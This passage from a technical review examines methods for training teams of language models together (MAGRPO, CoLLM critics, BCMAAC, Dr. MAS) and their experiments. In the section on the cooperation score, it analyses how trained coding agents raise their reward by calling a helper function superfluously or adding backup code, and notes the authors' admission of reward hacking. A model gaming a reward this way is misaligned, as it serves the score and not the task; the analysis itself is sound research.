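| A, B | 7 | 3, 4 | 1, 6 |
| B, A | 7 | 4, 3 | 6, 1 |
| B, B | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The harmful split has three equilibria. In two of them the agents choose differently, and the team gets 7. In the third, each agent chooses A or B with equal probability. If agent 2 chooses A with probability $q$, agent 1 expects $5q + (1-q) = 4q + 1$ from A and $6q$ from B, which are equal when $q = 0.5$. The same holds for agent 2. The team averages $(10+7+7+0)/4 = 6$ in this third equilibrium, so all three give the team less than the available 10.

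With the safe split, an agent gets more reward by choosing A, whatever its partner does. Any symmetric split works if the only agent to choose B gets less than 5 of the 7, so the designer of this game has plenty of room for error. Larger teams and longer tasks may well leave less room. But Liu and colleagues' experiments include no team trained on individual rewards, so the game is their only direct evidence.

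Agents that share a reward can still miss the best outcome. In the climbing game, they can settle for a reward of 7 when 11 is available.

### Whether MAGRPO escapes independent learning

Liu and colleagues also object that earlier methods with individual rewards don't guarantee convergence, because each agent learns independently while its partners change. The same objection applies to MAGRPO. On a single-turn task, an independent learner that receives the shared reward, sees the same $K$ rollouts and also skips the division by the standard deviation makes the same update as a MAGRPO agent, because both subtract the same mean from the same rewards and multiply the result by the gradient of the agent's own log-probability.

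Any convergence guarantee for one therefore applies to the other. The proofs by Peshkin, Leonardos and their colleagues cover independent learners that share a reward, within the limits described in the previous section.

The important change is the shared reward. With it, agent 1 in the matrix game expects $7 + 3q$ from A and $7q$ from B, where $q$ is the probability that its partner chooses A. A is therefore better by $7 - 4q$. This gap shrinks from 7 to 3 as the partner learns to choose A, so agent 1's environment is non-stationary, but A remains the better choice. Under the harmful split, the gap is $1 - 2q$, which turns negative once the partner chooses A more than half the time, and the partner's learning then pushes agent 1 towards B.

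A shared reward also does not prevent agents from overshooting when they update at the same time, as in the task where exactly one of two agents should answer. MAGRPO's coding experiments omit the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and their main protection against overshooting is a low learning rate.

When training spans several turns, MAGRPO uses some information that an independent learner lacks. It computes its baseline from rollouts that share the whole team's history, while an independent learner has access only to its own part of that history. Collecting a group of such rollouts at every turn multiplies the total number of rollouts, a problem discussed in the section on CoLLM.

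### How much an agent learns from a shared return

As the introduction showed, a return $G$ that is the sum of $n$ independent contributions, each with variance $v$, has variance $nv$. The correlation between one agent's contribution, $c_i$, and the return is therefore

$$\frac{\text{Cov}(c_i, G)}{\sqrt{\text{Var}(c_i)\,\text{Var}(G)}} = \frac{v}{\sqrt{v \cdot nv}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

That is 0.71 for two agents and 0.32 for ten. If the contributions are also normally distributed and the baseline is accurate, an agent that did better than usual gets a positive advantage 75% of the time in a team of two and 60% of the time in a team of ten. With an uninformative signal, it would get one 50% of the time.

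Real contributions often don't add up this way. Suppose instead that the team succeeds only if every agent does its part correctly, and that each does so independently with probability $p$. The correlation between one agent's success and the team's is then as follows.

| Agents | Contributions add up | All must succeed, $p = 0.9$ | All must succeed, $p = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
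| 5 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.03 |

When the agents are reliable, the result is close to the simple sum. A large team of unreliable agents almost always fails, and an agent in it that did well gets nearly the same signal as one that did badly.

Older theory is consistent with both patterns. Yang and Liu (2026), in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, use a 2021 approximation in which, for a team of $N$, the variance of an agent's gradient is its own part plus $N-1$ times the part from the others. The effect of team size is much worse in a simple cooperative game from *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017), where the chance that an update from one sample points in the right direction falls exponentially with the number of agents.

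Instead of matching responses by number, OpenMLRL's software can combine every response from one agent with every response from the other. Four helper functions and four main functions then make 16 programs without generating more text. If the trainer averages over all 16, it evaluates every helper function alongside the same four main functions. When contributions simply add up, the main agent's part cancels exactly, and each helper function gets credit only for its own contribution. This requires more test runs, and the number of combinations grows as $K^n$, so it is practical only for small teams.

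Zhang's survey of team training lists MAGRPO's limitation as not directly addressing *free-riding*, in which an agent contributes little but still receives the team's reward. MAGRPO's main experiments all use two agents, the team size at which a shared return causes the least trouble.

### Two writers

In the first experiments, Liu and colleagues trained pairs of agents built on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. In one task, the agents summarized Reddit posts, one briefly and the other in detail. In the second, they expanded a scientific abstract into an introduction, one covering the background and the other the method. The agents wrote at the same time and did not communicate.

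The reward had three parts:

- **Structure** compares the two texts' lengths and their numbers of distinct words. A detailed summary earns full marks for length if it is 1.6 to 3.2 times as long as the short one.
- **Consistency** measures how much vocabulary the texts share.
- **Coherence** counts how many kinds of transition words they use, such as words that introduce a contrast or an example.

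The table gives the total return as a percentage of the maximum. The single model is Qwen3-4B, which has slightly more parameters than the pair.

| Method | Summaries | Introductions | Seconds per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 36.7 | 44.9 | about 6.5 |
| Untrained pair, writing in parallel | 23.2 | 59.6 | 2.1 |
| Untrained pair, one after the other | 21.7 | 87.7 | 4.3 |
| Untrained pair, one round of discussion | 22.3 | 76.6 | 4.3 |
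| MAGRPO | 94.5 | 93.1 | 2.1 |

The pair learned to coordinate in one sense. The right length for one summary depends on the length of the other, and the agents could not see each other's text, so they had to learn compatible lengths. The structure score for the summaries rose from 25.9% for the untrained parallel pair to 98.7% after training. The speed comes from writing in parallel rather than from training, since the untrained pair was just as fast.

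But none of the three parts measures whether a summary is accurate. The reward never uses the posters' own summaries, so a fluent account of the wrong post could score well. The consistency target for summaries is also very easy to meet, because they need to share only 3% of their vocabulary for full marks, and the untrained pair already scored 98.3%. Only the MAGRPO pair was trained on this reward. A single model trained on the same measures might have improved just as much, so the comparison gives little evidence on whether training two models works better than training one.

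### Two programmers

The coding experiments have a firmer measure of success. Two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a programming model, served as the helper and the main agent. They worked on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems with unit tests, and CoopHumanEval, which the researchers built from problems that are easier to divide.

The reward checks, in order, whether both functions are present, whether the code has valid syntax, what share of the tests it passes, and whether the main function uses the helper function. Scoring stops early if the main function is missing, the syntax is invalid, or no tests pass.

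Liu and colleagues compared the trained pair with a single 7-billion-parameter model and with untrained pairs. The table shows percentages for HumanEval first, then CoopHumanEval.

| Method | Tests passed | Cooperation score | Total return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single 7B model | 64.8 / 63.4 | – | – |
| Single 7B model, trained | 65.6 / 66.7 | – | – |
| Untrained pair, in parallel | 42.5 / 40.1 | 22.7 / 24.0 | 53.9 / 54.3 |
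| Untrained pair, one after the other | 56.4 / 55.2 | 35.1 / 35.2 | 63.1 / 62.5 |
| Untrained pair, one round of discussion | 41.2 / 41.9 | 30.2 / 34.8 | 57.5 / 59.5 |
| MAGRPO, one turn | 61.6 / 71.2 | 83.4 / 83.7 | 83.7 / 86.0 |
| MAGRPO, two turns | 68.4 / 75.0 | 84.9 / 86.3 | 86.7 / 88.5 |

The untrained parallel pair and one-turn MAGRPO use the same models and prompts, so comparing them best isolates the effect of training. Training raised the share of tests passed by 19 percentage points on HumanEval and 31 on CoopHumanEval, even though the main agent has to guess what the helper's function will do.

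The results are less impressive against the single 7B model. On HumanEval, the one-turn pair passed fewer tests than either the trained or the untrained single model. On CoopHumanEval, the pair beat the trained single model by 4.5 points, but the test set is small. OpenMLRL's public version has 82 problems, and the researchers' split would put about 20 of them in the test set, so one problem is worth about 5 points. The pair generated text 2.6 times as fast as the untrained single model on HumanEval, but took almost as long per problem because it wrote more.

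An October 2025 version of the work reports pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts solves a problem, for both the pair and a single model of the same size as each agent. The one-turn pair did better on the first attempt but gained less from further attempts. On CoopHumanEval, one attempt by the pair succeeded 68.2% of the time, compared with 62.5% for a single trained 3B model. But each attempt by the pair takes two model responses, and the single model reached 68.8% with three attempts. With ten attempts, the two were almost equal, at 81.2% and 81.0%. On HumanEval, the pair was ahead on the first attempt but well behind with three, at 55.6% against 64.5%.

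The two-turn results also depend on outside help. After the first turn, each agent received error reports from a syntax checker and from running the code, while the single model got neither the reports nor a second try. In the October 2025 version, the help came from Claude Sonnet 4, a much stronger model, which Liu and colleagues gave example tests and asked to correct errors and write a missing function. When the agents saw only their own earlier answers, the second turn was no better than the first, so its advantage comes from the feedback. The agents did have to learn to use that feedback, since their returns were at first lower with it than without it.

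### What the cooperation score measures

Most of the gain in total return comes from the cooperation score. Weights of 25% for structure, 12.5% for syntax, 25% for tests and 37.5% for cooperation reproduce all ten team returns in the table to within one point. Under these weights, cooperation accounts for about 23 points of the gain from one-turn training on HumanEval, and tests account for about 5. On CoopHumanEval, they account for about 22 and 8 points.

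The main agent earns a base bonus for calling the helper's function, and more if its own code does something substantial beyond that call. Its prompt says only that it can call the helper "if helpful", so the untrained pairs had no reason to aim for this bonus. The rise from about 23% to 83% shows that the agents learned to write code in the rewarded form, but not that the helper's function made the programs more likely to work.

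In the most common pattern among the programs, the main agent calls the helper's function and adds a complete solution of its own in case the call fails. For a problem about comparing two values, for example, the helper's function crashes if the second value is text, and the main agent's backup code takes over. The program can pass tests of that case without the helper, but both agents get the same advantage.

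Another program swaps upper and lower case in a string. The helper's function already handles a whole string, but the main function passes it one character at a time and joins the results. The loop is unnecessary, although a main function that only called the helper would not have earned the extra part of the bonus. Other programs divide the work sensibly. In one, the helper tests whether a number is prime, and the main agent uses the result to choose between two values.

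The bonus may still be useful for training, because a helper stops learning if the main agent stops calling it, and a reward for calling it keeps it involved. The designers are supplying by hand some of the credit that the shared return doesn't provide. This weakens the claim that a joint reward avoids elaborate reward design. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that such a simple reward is prone to *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its score without doing the task better.

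Training a second pair of models without the bonus would show whether the bonus improves the test results. Rerunning the tests with the helper's function replaced by an empty one would show how often the finished programs need the original.

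## CoLLM: a critic for each agent against one critic for the team

MAGRPO judges a message by comparing it with other messages sampled at the same point. Another option is to compare the message's return with the return predicted by a critic. In *Learning Decentralized LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Actor Critic* (ICML 2026), Liu, Chen and colleagues built two versions of this idea for teams of language models. CoLLM-DC gives each agent its own critic, which reads only that agent's history, while CoLLM-CC trains a single critic that reads every agent's history. Because the agents, tasks and rewards are the same in both versions, comparing them is the closest thing so far to a direct test of whether non-stationarity harms language models that train together.

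### The two updates

Both versions can learn from a single rollout. After each turn, the trainer computes an error, $\delta$, from the critic's predictions before and after the turn:

$$\text{CoLLM-DC:}\quad \delta_{i,t} = r_t + \gamma V_i(h_{i,t+1}) - V_i(h_{i,t})$$

$$\text{CoLLM-CC:}\quad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(\mathbf{h}_{t+1}) - V(\mathbf{h}_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is the team's reward for turn $t$, and $V$ is the predicted return from that point on, which is zero after the last turn. The error takes the place of the advantage in the policy gradient. For CoLLM-CC, agent $i$'s update is

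$$\nabla_{\theta_i} J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \delta_t\, \nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi_{\theta_i}(a_{i,t} \mid h_{i,t})\Big],$$

and CoLLM-DC uses $\delta_{i,t}$ instead. (The formulas leave out a correction for reusing rollouts after the policy has changed.) Each critic learns by reducing the square of its own error. The policy reads only the agent's own history in both versions, so the trainer can discard the critics after training.

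Suppose the critic predicts a return of 0.4 before a turn. The team then earns 0.1, and the critic predicts 0.7 for the remaining turns. With no discount, the error is 0.1 + 0.7 − 0.4 = +0.4, so the messages from that turn become more likely. The error assigns credit to individual turns, which a single final score can't do. In CoLLM-CC, every agent gets the same error for the same turn, so credit isn't divided between agents. In CoLLM-DC, all agents still share the team's reward, and their errors differ only because their critics read different histories.

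The update for the current turn relies partly on the critic's prediction for the next turn, a technique called *bootstrapping*. This makes the update less noisy than waiting for the final result would, but it also carries any error in the prediction into the update.

### Why a local critic's target moves

A correct local prediction is an average of the correct centralized predictions, weighted by how likely each partner history is:

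$$V_i(h_i) = \sum_{\mathbf{h}_{-i}} P(\mathbf{h}_{-i} \mid h_i)\, V(h_i, \mathbf{h}_{-i})$$

When partners learn, both parts of this sum change. $V$ changes because the partners will behave differently from now on, and $P$ changes because they have probably already written something different. A centralized critic can read what they have written, so it avoids the change in $P$ but not the change in $V$.

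For example, suppose the programming team has finished its first turn and has one left. It will succeed 90% of the time if the helper's first function was correct, and 50% of the time if it was wrong. Early in training, when 30% of the helper's functions are correct, the main agent's local critic should predict 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.62. Once 80% are correct, it should predict 0.82, even though the main agent's own history can be identical in both cases. A centralized critic reads the helper's code, so it can predict 0.9 or 0.5 throughout training, as long as the agents' behaviour in the second turn stays the same.

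An outdated critic can mislead training when its error is larger for some messages than for others. If its predictions are too low by the same amount after every message, the messages keep their order and the error only adds noise. But the helper's skill matters only when the main agent calls it. If the helper has improved and a local critic's predictions still reflect the helper's earlier skill, the critic undervalues only the calls, so the update can push the main agent away from calling just as it becomes worthwhile.

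### The cost of doing without a critic

MAGRPO avoids prediction errors by sampling real outcomes, but this gets expensive over several turns. At the first turn it samples $K$ joint responses. Each leads to a different history, and each of those needs $K$ new responses of its own for a fair comparison. The rollouts form a tree that grows by a factor of $K$ at every turn. With $n$ agents and $H$ turns, the number of model calls is

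$$nK + nK^2 + \dots + nK^H = \frac{nK(K^H-1)}{K-1}.$$

For two agents:

| Turns | One rollout | Tree with $K=2$ | Tree with $K=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 40 |
| 4 | 8 | 60 | 680 |
| 8 | 16 | 1,020 | 174,760 |

The extra samples reduce noise in the gradient. If all branches were independent, its variance at turn $t$, counting from zero, would fall by a factor of $K^{H-t}$. The reduction is smaller in practice because branches that share their early turns tend to have similar returns, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

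A trainer could also run $K$ complete rollouts from the start and compare only those. With two agents, four turns and $K=4$, that takes 32 calls instead of 680. But by the third turn the rollouts have different histories, so a good message after a bad start can look worse than a bad message after a good start. A critic addresses this because it is trained on earlier rollouts, so the trainer can use it to evaluate a message without sampling alternatives from the same point.

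### What happened in the experiments

Liu and colleagues compared the three methods on teams of two. The writing tasks are the same as in the MAGRPO experiments and last one turn. In the coding task, a 3-billion-parameter helper and a 4-billion-parameter main agent have two turns, with feedback from a syntax checker and tests in between.

Two more tasks use the game Minecraft, and each lasts four turns. In the first, the agents build a string of letters, such as "ICML". Each agent has two kinds of block, and neighbouring blocks should be of different kinds. In the second, they build a house while fighting off spiders. In both tasks, the overlap between what the agents build and the target is measured as the number of positions in both divided by the number in at least one.

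The table shows percentages averaged over five runs. The single model has about as many parameters as the pair and trains with a critic, but it has only one turn.

| Task | Untrained pair | Single model, trained | MAGRPO | CoLLM-DC | CoLLM-CC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, return | 22.7 | 94.7 | 93.5 | 95.4 | 95.2 |
| Introductions, return | 49.0 | 95.3 | 93.1 | 94.1 | 95.0 |
| Coding, pass rate | 50.0 | 62.5 | 74.3 | 59.1 | 75.2 |
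| Letters, overlap | 5.9 | 49.8 | 50.6 | 44.6 | 68.5 |
| House, overlap | 46.1 | 55.9 | 50.9 | 46.8 | 52.7 |
| House, health left | 21.8 | 100.0 | 80.2 | 43.8 | 86.4 |

All three methods do about equally well on writing. On coding, MAGRPO and CoLLM-CC are nearly tied, and CoLLM-DC is about 15 points behind. CoLLM-CC has a clear lead only on the letters task. On the house task, it beats the other two methods, but the single model beats all three, partly because it doesn't have to guess whether a partner is dealing with the spiders.

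Training with local critics may also have made the pair less able to find some working solutions. With ten attempts at each coding problem, the CoLLM-DC pair succeeded 62.8% of the time and the untrained pair 68.8%. CoLLM-CC reached 86.5% and MAGRPO 85.3%.

CoLLM-CC settled after about 2,000 training steps on coding, while MAGRPO needed about 5,000. CoLLM-DC was still oscillating at about 4,500. However, training a critic takes extra compute. The full coding run took 11.1 hours on one H200 chip for CoLLM-CC and 13.4 for CoLLM-DC, but only 4.5 for MAGRPO, which used slightly more samples. If one step is one sample, CoLLM-CC took about 2.6 hours to settle and MAGRPO about 2.3. CoLLM-CC's critic therefore saved samples but not computing time on this two-turn task. It should save more on longer tasks, where the rollout tree is much larger.

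The test sets are very small, with 16 coding problems and two buildings for each Minecraft task. The gap between the two critics on coding is two to three problems. Averaging over five runs reduces the randomness of training, but it can't show whether the result would hold on other problems.

### What theory says about the two critics

Older theory gives no reason to expect local critics to do worse. As noted in the section on small games, both kinds of critic give the same policy gradient on average if their predictions are accurate. In *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021) also proved that the centralized critic's gradient is at least as noisy as a local critic's.

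In their example, two agents make breakfast. Agent 1 chooses cereal or pickles, and agent 2 chooses milk or vodka. Cereal with milk earns 3, pickles with vodka earn 1, and the other combinations earn 0. If agent 2 chooses at random, a local critic always values cereal at 1.5. A centralized critic, which takes both choices as input, values it at 3 when agent 2 picks milk and at 0 when agent 2 picks vodka. Both critics' values average 1.5, but the centralized value has a variance of 2.25 and the local one has none. The extra detail is correct, but agent 1 can't use it because it must choose without knowing what agent 2 will do.

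In experiments with small neural networks, Lyu and colleagues found that the two kinds of critic usually performed about equally, though the centralized critic was less stable on a few tasks. In one task, two agents clean a maze with two paths and should take one each. With a centralized critic, both learned to take the longer path. In another task, two agents can push a heavy box to a near target worth 10 or a far one worth 100. With either kind of critic, they learned to choose the near target.

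The critics in the breakfast game score the agents' current actions, and their scores multiply the gradient directly. CoLLM's critics instead predict the return from the histories so far, and the update subtracts that prediction as a baseline. *Centralized Critics for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (McAlinden, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed that a baseline that includes the partners' histories can reduce noise. In a made-up example, a partner's earlier work is equally likely to be good or poor, and the agent then sends a message slightly better than its usual ones.

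| | Partner's work is good | Partner's work is poor |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return after this message | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Centralized baseline | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Local baseline | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Advantage with the centralized baseline | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Advantage with the local baseline | +0.4 | −0.2 |

The average advantage is +0.1 in both cases, but with the local baseline the agent sometimes gets a penalty for a good message because its partner did poor work earlier. The centralized baseline removes that noise.

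The centralized baseline does not always reduce noise. For a fixed message, let $\rho$ be the correlation, across partner histories, between the expected return and the centralized baseline, and let $\sigma_Q$ and $\sigma_V$ be their standard deviations. McAlinden and colleagues show that, with the same estimate of the return in both cases, the centralized baseline reduces noise exactly when $\rho > \sigma_V / (2\sigma_Q)$. In the table, $\rho$ is 1 and the threshold is 0.5. For a message whose value has little to do with how well the partner is doing, $\rho$ could fall below the threshold.

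CoLLM-CC uses its critic in both ways. Subtracting $V(\mathbf{h}_t)$ removes noise from what the partners wrote in earlier turns, but adding $V(\mathbf{h}_{t+1})$ introduces noise from what they have just written, as in the breakfast game. So we can't tell from either result whether CoLLM-CC or CoLLM-DC has the noisier updates.

All these results assume accurate critics, but real critics always lag behind the policies. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* suggests a trade-off in this case. Local predictions are usually harder to learn and tend to have larger errors, because the critic has to average over partner behaviour that it can't observe. Centralized predictions are easier to keep up to date but can make policy updates noisier.

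The CoLLM results fit this picture if the critics' errors matter more than noise, which is plausible for language models. CoLLM-DC and CoLLM-CC each made only about 2,100 updates on coding, which leaves a critic little time to learn such averages. A critic built from a language model can also read a partner's code directly and may recognize a bug without learning from scratch what bugs look like.

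### Moving partners or missing information

Liu and colleagues attribute the oscillations on coding to sparse rewards, since a single wrong token can break a program and make the reward drop abruptly. On Minecraft, they argue that non-stationarity builds up over the four turns and makes the local predictions unstable. In their conference slides, they attribute CoLLM-DC's shortfall on both kinds of task to non-stationarity.

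CoLLM-CC learned from the same sparse rewards without oscillating, so sparse rewards can't be the whole explanation. They could still make the problem worse for a local critic. When the reward drops from high to low while the main agent's code stays the same, a centralized critic can relate the drop to the helper's code, but a local critic can only treat it as random.

The number of turns doesn't predict the size of the gap either. CoLLM-CC leads CoLLM-DC by 16 points on coding, which has two turns. On the tasks with four turns, it leads by 24 points on the letters, but on the house it leads by only 6 points in overlap and by 43 in remaining health. The gaps seem to be large where the right move depends on what the partner has just done, such as which blocks it has placed or whether it has attacked a spider. But the tasks also differ in their rewards, models and feedback, so this explanation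 is tentative.

Liu and colleagues also report that CoLLM-DC had trouble converging on the introductions, and they attribute this to the critics' local information. That explanation doesn't work here, because the task has one turn and both agents' prompts contain the same abstract, so each critic has the same information about the task as a centralized critic would. The partner's learning also changes the correct prediction by the same amount for both kinds of critic. Any instability must have another cause, such as training two separate critics or chance differences between runs.

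On the longer tasks, a local critic is at a disadvantage both because its partners change and because it can't see what they have written. The second problem would remain even if the partners never learned anything. Liu and colleagues reduced it somewhat by giving both kinds of critic the turn number and the previous turn's reward, information a local critic often wouldn't have. The coding agents also see their test results, but a reward of 3 out of 6 doesn't show whether the helper's function or the main agent's code needs fixing.

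Training one agent while its partner's weights stay fixed would separate the two explanations. The agent would train once with a local critic and once with a centralized one, then again with each critic while its partner also learns.

| | Partner frozen | Partner learning |
|---|---|---|
| **Local critic** | missing information only | missing information and a moving partner |
| **Centralized critic** | neither | a partly moving partner |

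Freezing the partner shows whether the gap between the critics comes from the partner's learning, in which case it disappears, or from missing information, in which case it stays the same. The two critics should be compared within the same column, because freezing a partner also limits how well the team can do. A second test would pause both policies from time to time and train the critics until their predictions stop improving. If CoLLM-DC then caught up, outdated predictions would be the likely cause of the gap.

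McAlinden and colleagues ran experiments similar to the frozen-partner column, but without language models. Some agents learn while their partners follow fixed policies that the trainer doesn't control. One type of critic receives only the learning agents' histories, and the other also receives the fixed partners' histories. The critics given the partners' histories matched or beat the others and often learned from fewer samples. Since the partners' policies never changed, the benefit came from information about the partners, which in these tasks includes clues to which of many possible partners is present.

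Missing information alone can therefore make a critic perform worse. CoLLM's results show that a centralized critic can work much better than local ones for language models, but we can't tell from them how much of the difference comes from non-stationarity.

### Giving agents an estimate of the task and their partners

A centralized critic helps only during training. Afterwards, each agent still has to infer the state of the task and what its partner is likely to do from its own history. *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration*, from the same research group, introduced BCMAAC, which trains a small additional network to estimate both.

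At each turn, the network reads a structured summary of what the agent can observe, such as a map of the area it has seen and the facts it has received from its partner. It combines this with a memory of earlier turns to produce a set of numbers, which the agent's policy uses along with its text history. During training, the network also has to make two predictions:

- **The state of the task**, for example which pillars can safely support a bridge.
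- **The partner's next action**, as one of four types. In the bridge task, these are placing blocks, scouting, communicating and doing nothing.

After each rollout, the trainer checks these predictions against the hidden state of the environment and the partner's actual action. The network therefore gets feedback on every turn, even when the reward arrives only at the end. The centralized critic reads all the agents' sets of numbers instead of their text. After training, the trainer discards the critic and the prediction outputs, but each agent keeps the network.

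The experiments cover six tasks for two agents. In Minecraft, the agents gather resources with different tools or build a bridge from opposite sides of a gap. In the search tasks, they combine evidence in two languages, or from tables and text. In the last two tasks, one agent can only read the state of a simulated phone or file system, and the other can only change it.

The table compares BCMAAC with an ordinary centralized critic of the CoLLM-CC type. The two middle columns show variants with only one of the predictions. Scores are percentages averaged over five runs.

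| Task | Centralized critic | Partner prediction only | Task prediction only | BCMAAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering resources | 78.4 | 83.7 | 88.9 | 92.8 |
| Building a bridge | 80.6 | 89.3 | 84.8 | 94.4 |
| Search in two languages | 45.1 | 50.9 | 51.6 | 53.2 |
| Search in tables and text | 47.6 | 49.4 | 53.3 | 58.5 |
| Phone | 59.2 | 64.5 | 70.4 | 77.5 |
| File system | 58.9 | 64.6 | 71.2 | 73.0 |

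BCMAAC scores highest on every task, 8 to 18 points above the centralized critic. Predicting only the partner's action adds 5.4 points on average over the six tasks, and predicting only the state of the task adds 8.4. Predicting the partner's action is more useful than predicting the state only on the bridge task, where the agents build towards each other and have to divide the work.

This is weak evidence that missing information about the task was a bigger obstacle than uncertainty about the partner. The partner prediction has only four categories, so a more detailed one might have helped more. Predicting a partner's action also helps when the partner never learns, so the benefit of prediction does not measure the harm from non-stationarity. The experiments include neither local critics nor frozen partners.

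The comparison also changes several things at once. BCMAAC's policies get the network's output as an extra input, and its critic reads that output instead of text. Both middle columns include these changes. Testing a version with the same network but neither prediction would show how much the structured summary contributes alone.

Replacing the text with a short set of numbers also risks discarding information that BCMAAC's critic needs to predict the future return. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with a game in which two agents listen for a tiger behind one of two doors before they open one. A critic that is given the tiger's location, but not what the agents have heard, values listening at about −18 wherever the tiger is. The correct value is about +20 for a pair that has already heard the tiger clearly, because both agents are about to open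 the safe door. BCMAAC's network has a memory, so it can keep track of what an agent has learned, but nothing guarantees that it keeps enough.

The test sets are again small, ranging from three bridge maps to 30 questions for the search in two languages. The method also needs a designer to write the structured summary for each task, and an environment that can supply the correct answers for training. A simulated file system can be used to check whether the editing agent has received the right path, but an open-ended research project may have no comparable record of what the agents should have believed at each turn.

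## Dr. MAS: a separate reward baseline for each agent

CoLLM gets a better baseline by training a critic. *Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps GRPO's average reward but computes it separately for each agent, using only the rollouts in which that agent acted. This requires no extra model or rollouts.

### Why one average doesn't suit every agent

In MAGRPO's experiments both agents write at every turn, so they have the same average reward. In many teams, the agents don't all write at every turn. Feng and colleagues train one team that answers questions with a search engine. A verifier reads the evidence so far and decides whether it is sufficient. If it is, an answer agent writes the reply. Otherwise, a search agent writes a query. In one example, the question asks for the county where the racing driver Mark Dismore was born. The first search finds the town of Greenfield,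 Indiana, the verifier judges this insufficient, and a second search finds the county. Another rollout of the same question might contain one search or none.

The search agent may therefore act mostly in rollouts where the team is struggling, so its average reward can differ from the group's. GRPO still normalizes every reward $R$ with the whole group's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$.

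Suppose nine of ten rollouts succeed, so $\mu = 0.9$ and $\sigma = 0.3$. The search agent writes one query in a rollout that succeeds and one in a rollout that fails. Its advantages are +0.33 and −3, so the failure dominates its update.

Feng and colleagues prove a lemma about the size of such updates. Let $g_k$ be the gradient from one of agent $k$'s messages, and $z_k$ the same gradient before the advantage multiplies it. Let $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k^2$ be the mean and variance of the reward over agent $k$'s messages. Then, averaging over those messages,

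$$\mathbb{E}_k\big[\|g_k\|^2\big] = \mathbb{E}_k\big[\|z_k\|^2\big]\;\frac{\sigma_k^2 + (\mu_k - \mu)^2}{\sigma^2} + \Delta_k.$$

The proof splits the average of $\|z_k\|^2$ times the squared advantage into the product of the two factors' averages plus the factors' covariance, $\Delta_k$. The average of $(R-\mu)^2$ over the agent's messages is the variance of the agent's rewards plus the squared gap between their mean and $\mu$, which gives the fraction. Feng and colleagues expect $\Delta_k$ to be small because the reward depends on the final result, while $z_k$ depends mostly on the wording of one message.

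In the example, the search agent's mean is 0.5 and its variance 0.25, so the fraction is (0.25 + 0.16)/0.09, or about 4.6. The agent's gradients are typically about twice as long as they would be if its rewards matched the group's.

Dr. MAS replaces the group's statistics with the agent's own:

$$A_k = \frac{R - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

The two queries now get +1 and −1, and the fraction becomes exactly 1. The change mainly affects noise and step size. Subtracting the wrong average doesn't bias the update, for the reason given in the introduction.

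### The experiments

Feng and colleagues tested a mathematics team and the search team described above. In the mathematics team, a solver proposes a solution and a verifier accepts it or sends it back, for at most two rounds. Both agents use Qwen3 models with 4 or 8 billion parameters, and training uses eight rollouts per problem. The search team uses Qwen2.5 models with 3 or 7 billion parameters, with five rollouts per question and at most four turns. They trained each team once with shared weights and once with separate weights.

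The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over 16 samples per question and then over six mathematics or seven search benchmarks.

| Task and model | Weights | Single agent, GRPO | Team, GRPO | Team, Dr. MAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 4B | shared | 55.9 | 56.8 | 59.0 |
| Mathematics, 4B | separate | 55.9 | 57.5 | 61.1 |
| Mathematics, 8B | shared | 56.6 | 57.8 | 62.3 |
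| Mathematics, 8B | separate | 56.6 | 58.1 | 60.7 |
| Search, 3B | shared | 32.5 | 34.8 | 36.7 |
| Search, 3B | separate | 32.5 | 34.5 | 36.9 |
| Search, 7B | shared | 42.1 | 41.5 | 42.5 |
| Search, 7B | separate | 42.1 | 28.0 | 43.8 |

Dr. MAS beats GRPO in every row. Feng and colleagues report overall gains of 5.6% on mathematics and 15.2% on search. These are relative gains, equivalent to average increases of 3.2 and 5.3 percentage points.

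Most of the search gain comes from the last row, where GRPO failed badly. The search agent's gradient norm, a measure of the size of its update, rose above 80 and then stopped being a valid number. The team of agents learned not to call the search agent at all. The other three search settings gained about 1.8 points on average. The results don't show how much scores vary between repeated training runs, so it is hard to say how often GRPO would fail this way or how much of the smaller gains is due to chance.

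The gradients were also unstable in less extreme runs. With separate 3B models, GRPO produced repeated gradient spikes in all three agents of the search team, with the largest in the search agent. Dr. MAS kept the gradients much smoother in all three. It also improved GSPO, a relative of GRPO, from 34.0% to 37.1% on the same task.

Feng and colleagues tested the mean and the deviation separately on the 7B search team whose agents have separate weights. The table shows each version's scores and the advantages it would give in the made-up example.

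| Mean | Deviation | Successful query | Failed query | Scale factor | Search score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| group's | group's | +0.33 | −3.00 | 4.6 | 28.0 |
| agent's | group's | +1.67 | −1.67 | 2.8 | 39.1 |
| group's | agent's | +0.20 | −1.80 | 1.6 | 42.9 |
| agent's | agent's | +1.00 | −1.00 | 1.0 | 43.8 |

The scores rise as the factor falls, which is what the lemma would suggest. But the comparison starts from the one run that collapsed, so it mainly shows that either change was enough to avoid the collapse. It also leaves out MAGRPO's approach, which doesn't divide by a deviation at all. Without that division, the search agent's advantages would be at most 1 in size under either mean.

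### How much the lemma explains

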